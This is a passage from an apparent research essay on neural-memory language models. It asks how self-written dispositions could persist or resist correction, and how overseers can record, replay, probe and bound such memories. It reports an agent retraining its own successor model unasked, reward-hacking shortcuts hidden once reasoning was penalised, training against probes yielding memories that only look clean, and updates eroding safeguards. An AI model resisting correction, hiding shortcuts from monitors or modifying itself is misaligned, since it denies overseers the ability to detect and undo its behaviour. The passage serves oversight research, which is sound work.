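where $M_0$ is the starting memory and $u_i$ is what write $i$ added. This is a form of linear attention, or attention without the softmax. Liu and colleagues prove that the same form covers multilayer memories whose last layer is linear, and that momentum only changes the weights on the contributions. On this account, the inner loop is part of a fixed way of mixing information that the outer loop has learned.

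This is a strong argument against reading much into words such as "surprise" and "memorization", but the reversed-gradient result may not apply to Titans. LaCT and ViTTT use an inner loss based on the product of the memory's output and the value, so the gradient for a matrix memory is $-vk^{\top}$. Reversing it flips the sign of every stored value, and the outer loop can learn to undo that. In Titans, $u_i$ is $2\theta(v_i - M_{i-1}k_i)$, which depends on what the memory already holds. Reversing that update would amplify the old content, and flipping $v$ wouldn't undo this. Liu and colleagues expect their theorems to cover Titans but have not tested it.

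In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues also classify test-time memorization as in-context learning, because what the model learns disappears when the context ends. They call it "parametric" because the model stores the information in weights instead of keeping every token. But they classify pretraining as in-context learning too, with the whole training set as the context. Since pretraining can produce lasting dispositions, classifying a memory as in-context learning doesn't show that it's harmless.

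The skeptical view is right about the mechanism when the memory has a fixed controller and resets after each conversation. The model isn't subverting a separate training process meant to correct it.

### What could still make a difference

A memory's capacity affects how much of the model's behavior a write could alter. An LSTM usually carries only a vector from one token to the next, while Tandon and colleagues' design can change more than a tenth of a model's weights. If Chen and colleagues' result extends to other designs, a larger memory would need longer training sequences to learn to forget. Developers who enlarge a memory without lengthening the training sequences might therefore make old writes harder to displace, even if the model isn't pursuing a goal.

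Memory updates count as in-context learning only if the memory disappears with its context. A saved memory does not, and a memory whose parts update at different speeds might not either. The slower-updating layers in Hope form a chain of blocks, some of which change much less often than others. Behrouz and colleagues consider this an advantage because knowledge lost from a fast block may survive in a slower one and return later. An unwanted disposition might return in the same way after a user had apparently corrected it, but they did not test for this.

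The clearest difference is that the controller changes. In self-modifying Titans, early writes can weaken later writes for the same input, including those that would restore the write strength. If the strength falls close to zero, that input can barely raise it again, although other inputs with overlapping keys still could.

A gate that earlier writes have closed differs from a fixed controller that would have blocked the new write anyway. The closed gate wouldn't exist in the trained weights, so inspecting them might not reveal it. The outer loop could correct it only if training included the sequence of writes that closes it.

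### How much depends on the trained controller

When the controller is fixed, its slow weights determine how it responds to every combination of text and memory. So if the model steers its memory during use, the rule it follows must already have existed when training ended. The weak protections in the inner loop do little to stop such a rule from operating, but they don't create it. Much of the steering problem therefore reduces to whether ordinary training has produced a controller with an unwanted goal.

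The memory matters less for a goal that the slow weights already contain. A controller that always favored skipping tests would do so even with an empty memory, and the inner loop couldn't change that preference. The controller wouldn't need its memory to protect the goal from the user's corrections, although it could still use the memory to hide information or prepare for a later opportunity.

Neural memory makes more of a difference when a goal comes from the context. Suppose a user tells the assistant to finish a task quickly, and the controller has learned to protect early instructions because later text in training was often misleading. The assistant might then resist the user's later request to be careful, even though neither the instruction nor the learned habit is an unwanted goal on its own.

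A search for bad goals in the controller could miss this case. Krueger and colleagues similarly note that removing an incentive for a behavior doesn't prohibit the behavior, which may still occur incidentally. The memory states that Buitrago Ruiz and Gu studied are another example, because the models handled them badly without any apparent reason to.

Such cases need different training, in addition to ordinary work on the controller's goals. Developers could adapt Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's method by starting some training conversations with a memory from an earlier conversation that contained the opposite instruction, then rewarding the model for following the new instruction. For a self-modifying controller, the training conversations would also need to be long enough for its gates to close.

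## How long a self-written disposition could last

An assistant that protects an early instruction is a problem only while that instruction still affects it. To entrench a disposition, a write has to change behavior in many situations, fit into a memory that also stores everything else, and survive whatever the model reads next. Survival looks like the main obstacle, because developers normally reset the memory after each context.

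### Whether a small update can change a disposition

A broad disposition may need little room in memory. One write to a matrix memory adds a single value, which pushes the output in the same direction for every query that overlaps positively with the key. Kuo and colleagues made a similarly simple edit to safeguarded models, and removing one direction from the weights was enough to make them refuse less often.

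Weights can hold a user's preferences. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) simulated ten long software projects and had a language model list what an assistant ought to remember from each. The language model then wrote about 20 short practice conversations for each item, and the researchers fine-tuned a small set of added weights on them. Without seeing the original conversations, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 94.3% of questions about the user's preferences and ways of working, and 78.2% of questions about the project's history. It did better on preferences partly because they are easier to guess. A model with no memory got 31.8% of those questions right, compared with 7.7% for project history. The grader checked only whether an answer contained the expected information, so a model could score well without following the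 preference in its work.

Dispositions can also shift when an update isn't designed to change them. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) adapted a model's weights to a plainly worded harmful request before the model answered it. They found that this weakened the safeguards of smaller models, while larger ones stayed close to their usual behavior. The paper also cites earlier studies in which standard fine-tuning quickly removed the effects of safety training.

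These changes are side effects of an update that lowers the loss on some text. Nothing in that loss preserves the model's refusals, so they can weaken. The model doesn't choose the change, and the change serves none of the model's goals. The findings suggest that a few gradient steps can change a disposition, but they don't show that a model can pick which one to change. Ordinary updates could also erode a disposition that a model had written for itself, so it might be just as fragile.

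### Half-lives under constant forgetting

Suppose a write changes what a matrix memory returns for some key, and no later write disturbs that key. If the forgetting gate has the same value α at every token, the share of the change that remains after $n$ tokens is $(1-\alpha)^n$. Half of it remains after

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-\alpha)} \approx \frac{0.693}{\alpha}$$

tokens. The table shows how much this depends on α.

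| α | Half-life in tokens | Left after 4,000 tokens | Left after 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| 0.001 | 693 | 1.8% | Almost nothing |
| 0.0001 | 6,931 | 67% | 0.005% |
| 0.0000007 | About 1 million | 99.7% | 93% |

In a memory with two layers, forgetting shrinks both, so the output fades roughly twice as fast.

In a real model, α varies, so how long a disposition lasts depends on the product of all the $(1-\alpha)$ factors. A single token with α = 0.5 erases as much as 69 tokens with α = 0.01. A disposition could therefore survive a long, uniform document and then vanish when the subject changes, if the controller has learned to clear the memory there.

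It would be hard to train a model toward a half-life of a million tokens. If α comes from a sigmoid, the sigmoid's input has to be about −14, where the gradient is nearly zero. Training on sequences of 4,000 tokens, as in Titans, also does little to favor such a value. Over that distance, a half-life of 100,000 tokens preserves 97.3% of a write and a half-life of a million preserves 99.7%, so the two would give nearly the same loss.

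Information can last a long time in a model's memory without being useful. Some Mamba-2 heads kept more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens, which would give it a half-life of over 1.8 million tokens if the decay rate stayed constant. What these heads kept was mostly a hindrance.

### Overwriting

Later writes can remove an old one even if nothing fades. Under the delta rule, an exact write to the same key replaces the old value completely. Writes to other keys do less damage. If their keys point in random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions, each write removes a fraction $2\theta/d$ on average, and the half-life is about

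$$\frac{0.693\,d}{2\theta}$$

With 128 dimensions, exact writes (θ = 0.5) and no forgetting, later writes would halve an old write's effect in just under 90 tokens. At θ = 0.05, this would take just under 900 tokens. Overwriting and forgetting usually happen together, and their rates add. With θ = 0.05 and a forgetting rate of α = 0.001, an old write would lose half its effect in about 390 tokens.

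Real keys aren't random, so these figures are only a guide. A write under an unusual key could last far longer, while one that affects nearly every request would probably fade faster.

### Renewing a disposition

A disposition can last even if each write decays quickly, as long as the write keeps being repeated. Suppose α = 0.01 and the same write, with θ = 0.25 and a target value of 1, recurs every 69 tokens. The memory would settle into a cycle, rising to about 0.67 at each write and falling to 0.33 before the next. The cycle would continue for as long as the writes did.

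The model's own behavior could renew the disposition, but only if the controller stores a stronger value than the one it retrieved. If the memory returns 0.6 and the controller stores 0.6 again, surprise is zero and the write adds nothing, so forgetting continues as before.

Behavior can provide that extra strength when the disposition causes the model to write text that renews it. Suppose an assistant answers briefly whenever its memory is above 0.5, and the controller encodes every brief answer as a 1. With α = 0.01 and θ = 0.05 at each token, the memory would climb to about 0.91 and stay there.

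However, a lasting disposition isn't necessarily hard to reverse. If a user gets the assistant to write at length, and the controller encodes the new text as 0 under the same key with the same gates, the memory falls below 0.5 within six tokens and the loop stops sustaining itself. To resist this correction, the model would need an additional mechanism, such as a controller that writes the correction weakly or under a different key. Nobody appears to have looked for such a loop in a trained neural memory.

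The closest evidence comes from *Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which gave each simulated user a small set of added weights and updated it after every session, so that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model could answer questions about the user without seeing past conversations. Accuracy was 59.9% on new questions but fell to 32.4% when the researchers repeated the questions 80 sessions later. The model's habit of declining to answer when the user had never supplied the information did not fade, and accuracy on those questions was 81.7% at first and 88.1% a hundred sessions later.

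Fang and colleagues describe this as content decaying while habits remain, but the system rehearsed the habit throughout, because the training data for every session included new examples of declining. When the researchers left those examples out, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 88% to 1%. The experiment is good evidence that a rehearsed disposition can outlast the facts around it, but it doesn't show that dispositions are naturally more durable than facts.

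Rehearsal, which retrained the model on its earlier answers, also made some memories harder to correct. The model remembered old facts better but became much worse at facts that had changed, because it relearned the outdated values from those answers. Repeated writing measurably interfered with updating in this case, though the model was only following a training recipe.

Another result suggests that a disposition could drift if a model keeps rewriting it from its own latest version. When each session's training used the previous session's model as the teacher, errors built up from copy to copy, and memory collapsed in the later sessions. Using the original, frozen model as the teacher instead, with the recent memories in its prompt, removed the collapse and improved accuracy by about 14 points over the whole period.

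### What a reset removes

Antonelli and colleagues describe resetting the weights after each answer as standard practice in test-time training. A reset erases every earlier write, whatever its half-life, so in systems that do this, no write to the weights can directly affect the next conversation.

A disposition can return after a memory reset if the text that produced it is still available. A memory's contents depend only on its starting state and what the model has read, so rereading the same transcript recreates the same memory, apart from small rounding differences. An assistant that resets overnight and then rereads yesterday's conversation will also recreate the disposition. Clearing a disposition completely can require removing both the memory and the text that produced it, including any notes the model wrote.

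If developers save the memory instead, the half-life determines how much of a write lasts across sessions. The half-life is measured in tokens rather than days, so the memory does not fade between sessions. With a half-life of 693 tokens, only 0.7% of an earlier write would remain after a session of 5,000 tokens. If the half-life were a million tokens, half the write would remain after 200 such sessions. Saving the memory also puts the controller in states it may never have encountered in training, and the recurrent models studied by Buitrago Ruiz and Gu performed badly in such states.

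A third possibility is to move the contents of the memory into slower weights. In an interview about their work on "sleep" for language models, Behrouz and colleagues propose an offline phase that transfers knowledge from fast-changing layers to slow ones through distillation, where one part of a system learns to imitate another. The model also trains on synthetic data it generates from its recent experiences. Resetting the fast layers afterwards would not remove the transferred knowledge. Since distillation copies behavior, it might carry over a disposition along with the facts, and a disposition could also influence the synthetic data.

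### Hope's memory system

The slower-updating layers in Hope form what Behrouz and colleagues call a continuum memory system. It replaces the usual feed-forward layer with a chain of blocks, $B_1$ to $B_k$, so the output for an input $x_t$ is

$$y_t = B_k(\cdots B_2(B_1(x_t)))$$

Each block has its own chunk length, $C$. The block's weights $w$ stay fixed for $C$ tokens and then change by the sum of the gradient steps from that chunk:

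$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \sum_{t \in \text{chunk}} \theta_t \nabla \mathcal{L}_t$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is whatever loss suits the task, such as next-token prediction. An ordinary Transformer is the special case with one block that never updates during use.

Slow blocks are therefore a likely place for a self-written disposition to last. The formula has no forgetting term, so a block keeps what it has learned until later updates change it. Even if designers added 1% forgetting at each update, a block that updated every 2,000 tokens would take 69 updates, or about 138,000 tokens, to lose half of what it had learned.

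An isolated write would be harder to store in a slow block, because one token contributes only one of the 2,000 gradients in the sum, and the others may cancel it. A tendency that runs through the whole chunk would have a stronger effect, because its gradients point the same way. Slow blocks might therefore store dispositions better than one-off facts, although nobody has measured this.

The effect of a reset depends on how the blocks are connected. In the version Behrouz and colleagues call nested, each fast block resets at the end of its own context to a starting state learned by the next slower level. If the slower level keeps learning during use, that starting state can change. A disposition that had reached the slower level could then return to the fast block at every reset. In the two other versions, the slowest level learns all the starting states together. To restore the model as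 it was tested, an engineer would have to reset every level that had changed, not only the fastest.

Behrouz and colleagues' experiments suggest that the extra levels help preserve knowledge. In one, models used material in their context to learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with little written text, into English. When the models learned one language after the other, the ordinary model lost most of what it had learned. A version with three extra levels of memory did almost as well in this sequential test as the ordinary model did when it learned each language separately.

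In another test, models learned new categories of customer requests and encyclopedia summaries in sequence. The version with extra memory levels did better than a method that protects important weights from change, a method that relies on an external learner, and in-context learning.

The longest test was BABILong, in which a model has to combine facts scattered through up to 10 million tokens of text. After fine-tuning for the task, Hope still performed well at 10 million tokens, while Titans declined quickly beyond 1 million. Behrouz and colleagues mainly attribute this to Hope's multi-speed memory. Small models can do much worse on this test without the fine-tuning, so the result shows what the design can learn to retain rather than what it retains by default. All of these experiments measured knowledge and skill, and none gave the model a preference or a goal and then tried to change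 it.

### What deployed systems keep

No deployed system appears to keep a neural memory for a user between sessions. Dennis and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that the major platforms never update weights for individual users. In November, Fang and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, described the memory of production agents as almost entirely text. Servers can save the state of the Gated DeltaNet memories in open-weight models, but they do this mainly to avoid processing the same opening text twice.

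Cost is one reason. Fang and colleagues estimate that storing a user's history in weights becomes cheaper than putting all of it in the prompt after about 600 questions, but cheaper than retrieving a few relevant notes only after on the order of 100,000. They therefore suggest using weights for knowledge that thousands of users share. A disposition in a shared update would reach all those users, so a mistake would be more serious.

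*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that updating weights at runtime usually makes a model forget what it knew, unless the updates are very small, and that good text memory can replace runtime updates for most practical purposes. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* says companies would need good answers on privacy, poisoned data, testing and how to undo a bad update before letting deployed models keep learning.

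*ProTTT* (2026) trains a model so that updates during use build up a memory of a particular user, and proposes this as a lightweight way to keep that memory current. Dennis and colleagues' system is meant to run every night. In their experiment, it retained 80.4% of the tested knowledge, while repeatedly summarizing the conversation to fit the context window retained 36.8%. But they trained the weights once on all the conversations together, so they didn't test whether earlier memories survive many nights of later training. The decline over 80 sessions in Fang and colleagues' experiment suggests that preserving them could be difficult.

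Deliberate edits can last longer. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a 27-billion-parameter model edited itself over eight consecutive sessions, and its accuracy never fell. It preserved its gains by testing edits on practice problems and submitting only those that worked. The model was assigned to edit itself, with the aim of improving its task performance.

In an experiment in Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced the model behind its future instances without being instructed to. This comes closer to unrequested self-modification, though the agent used ordinary training tools rather than a neural memory.

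### Value change after deployment

Developers currently make the last change to a model's weights. They train the model, add safeguards, test the result and then freeze it. In the post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, Subramani, Arike and colleagues (2026) call this a last-mover advantage and argue that continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after release, would remove it.

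Subramani and colleagues are partly concerned about who chooses the training data. Before release, developers can remove tasks that reward bad behavior. After release, a model would learn from whatever job it has, and some jobs reward bad behavior. People paid by the billable hour can become less honest about their time, and an assistant rewarded in a similar way might too. Subramani and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

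A model might also change its values by thinking about them. If being helpful conflicts with being honest, for example, it may decide that one matters more and apply that conclusion more widely. An ordinary chatbot loses the conclusion when the conversation ends, but a model that could store it in its memory or weights would start the next conversation with it. This part of the argument comes closest to describing a self-written disposition, although the model may store the conclusion without intending to protect it.

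Shared memory adds a way for values to spread between copies of a model. Subramani and colleagues borrow an argument from Alex Mallen that values favoring long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they give a model a reason to pass them on, which a mere preference for short answers does not. For the argument to hold, these values don't have to be common at first, but some copy must have them and be able to affect what the others learn.

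If developers no longer made the last change to a model, safeguards would weaken even if the model's values stayed the same. Developers sometimes remove dangerous information from training data, but a model that keeps learning could acquire it later. Chan makes the related point that many training methods, including reinforcement learning from feedback, assume a single model that doesn't change. Tests done before release would also be weaker evidence about the model people later use.

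How much of this applies to neural memory depends on when the memory resets. If it returns to its trained state after every conversation, developers still make the last change that persists, and any new disposition can affect only one conversation. That limit isn't always strict, because a conversation might be an agent's task that runs for millions of tokens. Subramani and colleagues consider the risks much worse when updates are hard to read and can take a model arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested. They think companies are somewhat unlikely to release such systems to the public, but might use them internally for difficult research. Competition from open-source models could also lead companies to release them.

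A commenter thought the post should have discussed wireheading, where an agent takes control of its own reward signal. The commenter considered this likely in models that keep learning, given how often current models exploit flaws in their rewards. The reply was that the post should have mentioned wireheading, but that it is less central because a model could also take control of its reward during ordinary training, and a model that keeps learning doesn't necessarily have access to its reward.

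The same commenter also saw three advantages that the post had missed. An overseer that kept learning alongside the agent might recover after the agent found a way to exploit its biases. Lasting memory would let an agent make and keep commitments. What an agent chooses to remember might also reveal its values better than its outputs do, and would be harder to fake. This last advantage depends on being able to read the memory, which is much easier with text than with a matrix.

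Subramani and colleagues agree that continual learning could help as well as harm. If a deployed model misbehaved in a new situation, developers could retrain it quickly instead of adding another instruction to its prompt. They also suggest giving a model a little character training each day, to reinforce the intended values, before it goes back into use. Developers would then have the final influence on its values before each day's use, though the training would still have to overcome whatever the model had learned since the day before. For a neural memory, a reset is simpler, but it also erases everything useful the memory has learned.

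## What overseers can read, test and undo in a changing memory

To remove an unwanted disposition without resetting the whole memory, developers need to know what the memory holds and which writes put it there. They can measure the whole memory, but working out what the measurements mean is much harder.

### What a developer can record

A developer who runs the model can save the memory after any token, along with every key, value, gate and gradient that changed it. The developer can later restore a saved copy and rerun the inputs that followed, leaving out one conversation. No one can do either with a person's memory.

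Qwen3.8's published dimensions suggest that about 145 million numbers in its memory change while it runs. At two bytes per number, one copy of the memory would take about 290 megabytes, and a complete record with a copy saved after each of 100,000 tokens would take 29 terabytes. Saving only the keys, values and gates would take about a sixty-fourth of that, because a key and a value have 256 entries between them, while a 128-by-128 matrix has 16,384. A developer could also store just the text and recompute everything else from the starting weights.

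For a matrix memory without forgetting, this record lets a developer split the response to any query exactly into the starting memory's response plus one contribution from each write. The developer can then list the tokens that contributed most. But each contribution is only a vector, and the list doesn't show what later layers will do with it. All the writes also share the same matrix entries, so no part of the matrix stores just one fact.

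Querying the memory has a different limit, because a query returns only what is stored under keys similar to it. If a disposition is stored under a key that overlaps by 0.05 with the queries from test questions, the tests retrieve 5% of it. A developer can read a 128-by-128 matrix completely with 128 orthogonal queries, but must then work out which directions real text would use. A deep memory is harder to read, because its responses to two queries don't determine its response to a mixture of them.

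### Compared with a memory kept as text

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) notes that operators can remove a harmful document that a system retrieves, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

Readable text may not be the whole memory, though. *MEMENTO* (2026) studies models that replace blocks of their reasoning with short written summaries and keep the attention states cached for those summaries. The researchers put a five-digit passcode in a block, hid the block, and trained a classifier on the summary's cached states. The classifier recovered the digits 26.7% of the time for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 23.0% for a 32-billion-parameter one, compared with 10% for guessing. With a summary the model had written before the passcode appeared, accuracy was exactly at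 chance. A written summary is therefore a complete record only if the system discards the cached states and rebuilds them from the words alone.

### Replaying a session and removing one write

If a coding assistant starts skipping tests late in a long session, a developer can rerun the session from a saved memory and look for the point where the behavior changed. *FrontierReplay* (2026) explains that a server can reuse cached attention states up to almost any point in a text, but a recurrent layer can resume only from a state saved at exactly that point. Saving a copy of the state every 1,000 tokens would take about 29 gigabytes for a 100,000-token session, and the developer would never have to recompute more than 1,000 tokens to reach a given point.

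The developer must also decide whether to feed the assistant's original words back in or let it write new ones. Feeding in the original words isolates the memory's effect inside the network. Letting the assistant write freely also shows how its changed words would have altered its later inputs, but each run may then differ by chance, so the developer needs many runs.

To test whether one write caused the problem, the developer reruns the session with the write strength set to zero at that token. Subtracting the write from the final memory doesn't work. Suppose the first write takes a single-number memory from 0 to 1, and a second write with a target of 0 brings it down to 0.5. Subtracting the 1 that the first write added gives −0.5. Rerunning the session without the first write gives 0, because the second write then has nothing to correct.

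If the disposition came from hundreds of small writes, removing any one of them may make no visible difference. The developer would have to remove groups of writes, perhaps everything from one document or one hour.

### Memory on, frozen and reset

A simpler set of comparisons shows whether the memory is responsible. The developer asks the same question in fresh conversations that start from the saved memory with writing on, the saved memory with writing frozen, and the trained starting memory. If the assistant skips tests in the first two cases but not the third, the saved memory is causing the behavior. If it skips them in all three, the cause is probably the slow weights or the question. A fourth run should use the memory from an equally long session that never mentioned tests, since any full memory might change behavior a little.

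Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, applied tests of this kind to two trained models with linear test-time training memories. Both read about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*, with a reset every 2,048 tokens:

| Version | Perplexity, 760 million parameters | Perplexity, 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Normal writing | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Writes ignore the memory's own prediction | 13.15 | 11.68 |
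| No writing | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Writes reversed | 2,596 | 1,530 |

These models depend heavily on their writes. Freezing raised the loss by more than 1.4 nats per token, compared with 0.008 in the shared memory that Cai and colleagues built, so developers can't assume that a result from one design applies to another. Freezing also creates a condition that was absent from training, so the result probably overstates the memory's importance. The reversed writes illustrate this problem, because Liu and colleagues found reversal harmless in other designs after retraining their models with it.

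The second row matters more for safety. In the plain delta rule, the memory's own prediction lets a new value replace an old one. (These models normalize the prediction first, so the remaining update still depends somewhat on the old memory.) Removing the prediction raised perplexity by only about 3%, so a memory could become harder to correct with little change in perplexity. Hu didn't test contradictory facts, so we don't yet know how much these models rely on this term to revise what they have stored.

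Song, Chen and colleagues reported a similar gap between loss and behavior in *Deployment-Memory LLM Test-Time Training Should Require Behavioral Evidence Beyond Perplexity*. They trained Qwen3 models on invented access codes with one small update to a set of added weights. The loss on the correct answers fell by about 0.5 to 0.7 nats, yet the models produced none of the codes when asked. A stronger update to the smallest model raised direct recall to 72.9%, but reduced the share of unrelated prompts on which it behaved properly from 97.9% to 9.7%.

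An overseer therefore can't use a change in loss as a substitute for asking the model about the behavior of interest. Song and colleagues recommend asking directly, in different words, after a delay, and after a conflicting instruction, while also testing unrelated behavior. They also suggest comparing updates made from a fresh start with updates made in a continuous stream, to separate one update's effect from that of everything before it.

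### What the memory contributes in hybrid models

Released models such as Qwen3.5 have both attention and a recurrent memory, so if only one is reset, the behavior may persist through the other. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a short context, kept either the attention cache or the recurrent state, and then asked a question.

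The models kept 64–98% of their ability to look up exact items with only the attention cache, and none of it with only the recurrent state. Instructions about style were preserved better in the recurrent state. Models told to answer only in a certain language did so 70–80% as well as normal with the recurrent state alone, but about 1% of the time with the attention cache alone. A persona also survived three to five times better in the recurrent state.

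In one example, a model that kept only the attention cache correctly named French as the language it was supposed to use, but answered an ordinary question in English. This matters for oversight because a model's account of its instructions may come from a different place than the disposition that controls its behavior.

Resetting half of a model's state could confuse it, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the attention cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the fact from the first context in the language requested in the second. The contexts were short and artificial, and nobody was trying to entrench anything. Still, the experiment suggests that the recurrent state in these hybrid models is more likely to hold a disposition, such as which language to answer in, than a specific fact, such as a password.

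*Selective State-Space Adaptation and Retrieval for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a simpler measurement, comparing a memory layer's normal output with its output when the memory is set to zero. The relative difference was 0.13 at the first token and just over 0.6 later in the prompt, so the memory was clearly in use, but an overseer can't tell from this difference what the memory contains.

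### Training probes on memory states

A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers inside a model to predict something a researcher already knows, such as a user's instruction. Fu, Liu and colleagues (*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, 2026) trained probes on the Gated DeltaNet memory of Qwen3.5-2B. They gave the model invented personal histories, each with a private condition, a secret word and three rules about how to respond. They trained the probes on 384 of these invented people and tested them on 128 others. The probes used only 8,192 of the memory's 4.7 million numbers, at reduced precision.

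The probes identified the private condition 84–89% of the time, the secret word 34–43% and the individual rules 35–50%, compared with 25% for guessing. After 24 turns of unrelated conversation, a probe trained at the start still identified the condition 42% of the time, compared with 21% for matched histories without the condition. These conversations were short, at under 1,000 tokens. The researchers didn't retrain the probe as the memory changed, so the drop in accuracy may exaggerate how much information the memory lost.

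Fu and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by transplanting the memory from one conversation into another with a different rule, leaving the attention cache alone. The model's preference shifted towards the transplanted rule in all 384 pairs. On average, the transplant made the answer that followed the new rule about six times as likely relative to the answer that followed the original one. Copying a memory back into its own conversation changed nothing.

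A positive probe result is better evidence than a negative one. In one test, the model followed two of the rules for 123 and 124 of 128 people, respectively, but probes identified those rules for only 47 and 45. The model may have read the rules through attention, and the probes covered less than 0.2% of the memory. Even so, an overseer who relied on the probes would have missed most of the instructions the model was following.

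Probes can also show where a memory fails. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) describes probes used to identify a person's profession from the state of a Mamba model. The probes were more accurate on versions of the text where the model also answered more accurately. The researchers concluded that the model was failing to store the information properly, not failing to retrieve it.

To use an ordinary probe, researchers must decide in advance what to look for. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, used a more open-ended method, adapted from Gurnee and colleagues, that finds the words an internal state makes more likely. In one prompt, a Mamba-2 model had to name the country north of the US state that contains the Space Needle. The prompt never mentioned Seattle, but "Seattle" was the top-ranked word in one layer's memory from the landmark's name to the end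 of the prompt. Midway through the question, the word had dropped out of the top 100 at every layer of the residual stream, where researchers usually look.

Across six kinds of task, this model's memory revealed intermediate ideas better than its residual stream did. But some ideas were easier to read in the residual stream. In one prompt, "May" became readable there but never reached the memory's top 100. After the model had read an 80-word list, only about seven of the earlier words were among the memory's top five predictions at any layer. An overseer would do best to read both the memory and the residual stream, and to expect to miss a lot even then.

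Reading an idea also didn't give the researchers reliable control over it. They edited memories to replace one idea with another and could often make the model name the new one. But on questions that required reasoning from the new idea, their best reported result from editing the memory alone was 19 correct answers out of 90, in a Mamba-3 model.

### Reading individual writes

In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) tried to build a dictionary of individual writes rather than examine a whole memory. Young used a version of a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes complicated internal states as combinations of a few recurring patterns. Each pattern in this version has the same form as a single write, a key multiplied by a value, so it can replace a write in the memory.

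Young replaced writes in Qwen3.5-0.8B with the closest active pattern and compared this with deleting the write. The replacement kept the model's predictions closer to normal at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. A simple formula also predicted how a pattern would change the score of a later word:

$$\text{change in score} \approx \Big[\prod (1-\alpha)\Big]\,(k \cdot q)\,(v \cdot u)$$

The product is the share of the write that remains after forgetting, $k \cdot q$ is the overlap between its key and the later query, and $v \cdot u$ measures how strongly its value points towards the word. For eight patterns that Young examined closely, the formula explained about 98% of the variation in the effects. On a broader set of 2,000 single edits, it predicted the direction of the change 84.6% of the time but predicted the size poorly.

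The method doesn't yet work reliably on larger models. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the replacement beat deletion only 48% of the time, and the formula failed. Fewer than 1% of the patterns reappeared when Young retrained the dictionary from a different random start, so two overseers could produce quite different catalogs of the same memory. Young also tried to change the 4-billion-parameter model's behavior by strengthening patterns. In each of one layer's 32 heads, he strengthened the ten patterns most linked to sentence boundaries, and line breaks fell by a third. A similar attempt to increase capitalized words had no effect, but it changed only a single head in another layer.

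Researchers can sometimes find a known fact, a rule or an unspoken word in a recurrent memory. Nobody appears to have used these methods to find a goal that a model wrote for itself, and researchers have studied the deeper, self-modifying memories much less than matrix memories.

### If training rewards a memory that looks clean

Once a probe works, developers might be tempted to train the model until the probe stops finding anything. The outer loop would then minimize

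$$L_{\text{predict}} + \lambda\, p(M)$$

where $p(M)$ is the probe's level of alarm and λ sets how much it counts. The controller can lower $p(M)$ by storing less of the unwanted information or by storing it in a form that the probe doesn't recognize. If the information helps prediction, the first option makes $L_{\text{predict}}$ worse and the second need not. Gradient descent could therefore produce a memory that only looks clean, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything.

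The nearest evidence is about written reasoning rather than memory. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, Google describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop doesn't show that the model took fewer shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

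The same pressure could be stronger with a memory probe, because gradients can flow from the probe straight into the controller and indicate exactly which changes would reduce the probe's signal. But removing information from a memory may sometimes be easier than disguising it. An experiment could test which happens by penalizing what a probe detects during training, then training a new probe on the finished model. If the new probe could still detect the information, the penalty had changed only its form. Transplanting the memory into another conversation would then show whether it still affected behavior.

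Until someone does this, developers have good reason to keep probes out of the training loss and use them only for inspection. Choosing among a few finished models by their probe scores also favors models that look clean to the probe, but the probe has far less influence this way than when a model is trained against it at every step.

### Limits built into the design

Developers can also limit what a memory can do, so that oversight depends less on reading it. Fixed gates would stop the controller from choosing a write strength or forgetting rate for each token. But the controller could still choose keys and values. A fixed gate also can't open for a user's correction and close for misleading text on a web page.

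Behrouz and colleagues suggest setting the gates once per chunk for speed. This limits how selectively the controller can act, but it gives a useful name the same gate settings as the irrelevant text around it.

Another option is to limit how far the memory can move from the state that developers tested. The Oxford Martin piece proposes such drift bounds, with a new evaluation whenever a model exceeds them. A memory could enforce a bound automatically if it decayed towards its trained starting state $M_0$ instead of towards zero:

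$$M_t = M_0 + (1-\alpha)(M_{t-1} - M_0) + U_t$$

If no write $U_t$ is larger than $c$, the memory can never be further than $c/\alpha$ from $M_0$. With α = 0.01 and $c$ = 0.02, the limit is 2, but a write would lose half its strength in 69 tokens even if no later write disturbed it. For writes to last ten times as long with the same limit, each would have to be about a tenth as large.

Distance is also a crude measure of how much behavior has changed. In one of Young's tests, deleting a class of recognizable writes raised the loss by 0.005 bits per token, while random changes of the same size raised it by 0.226. A small change in an important direction could matter more than a large change elsewhere, so overseers should use behavioral tests alongside a drift bound.

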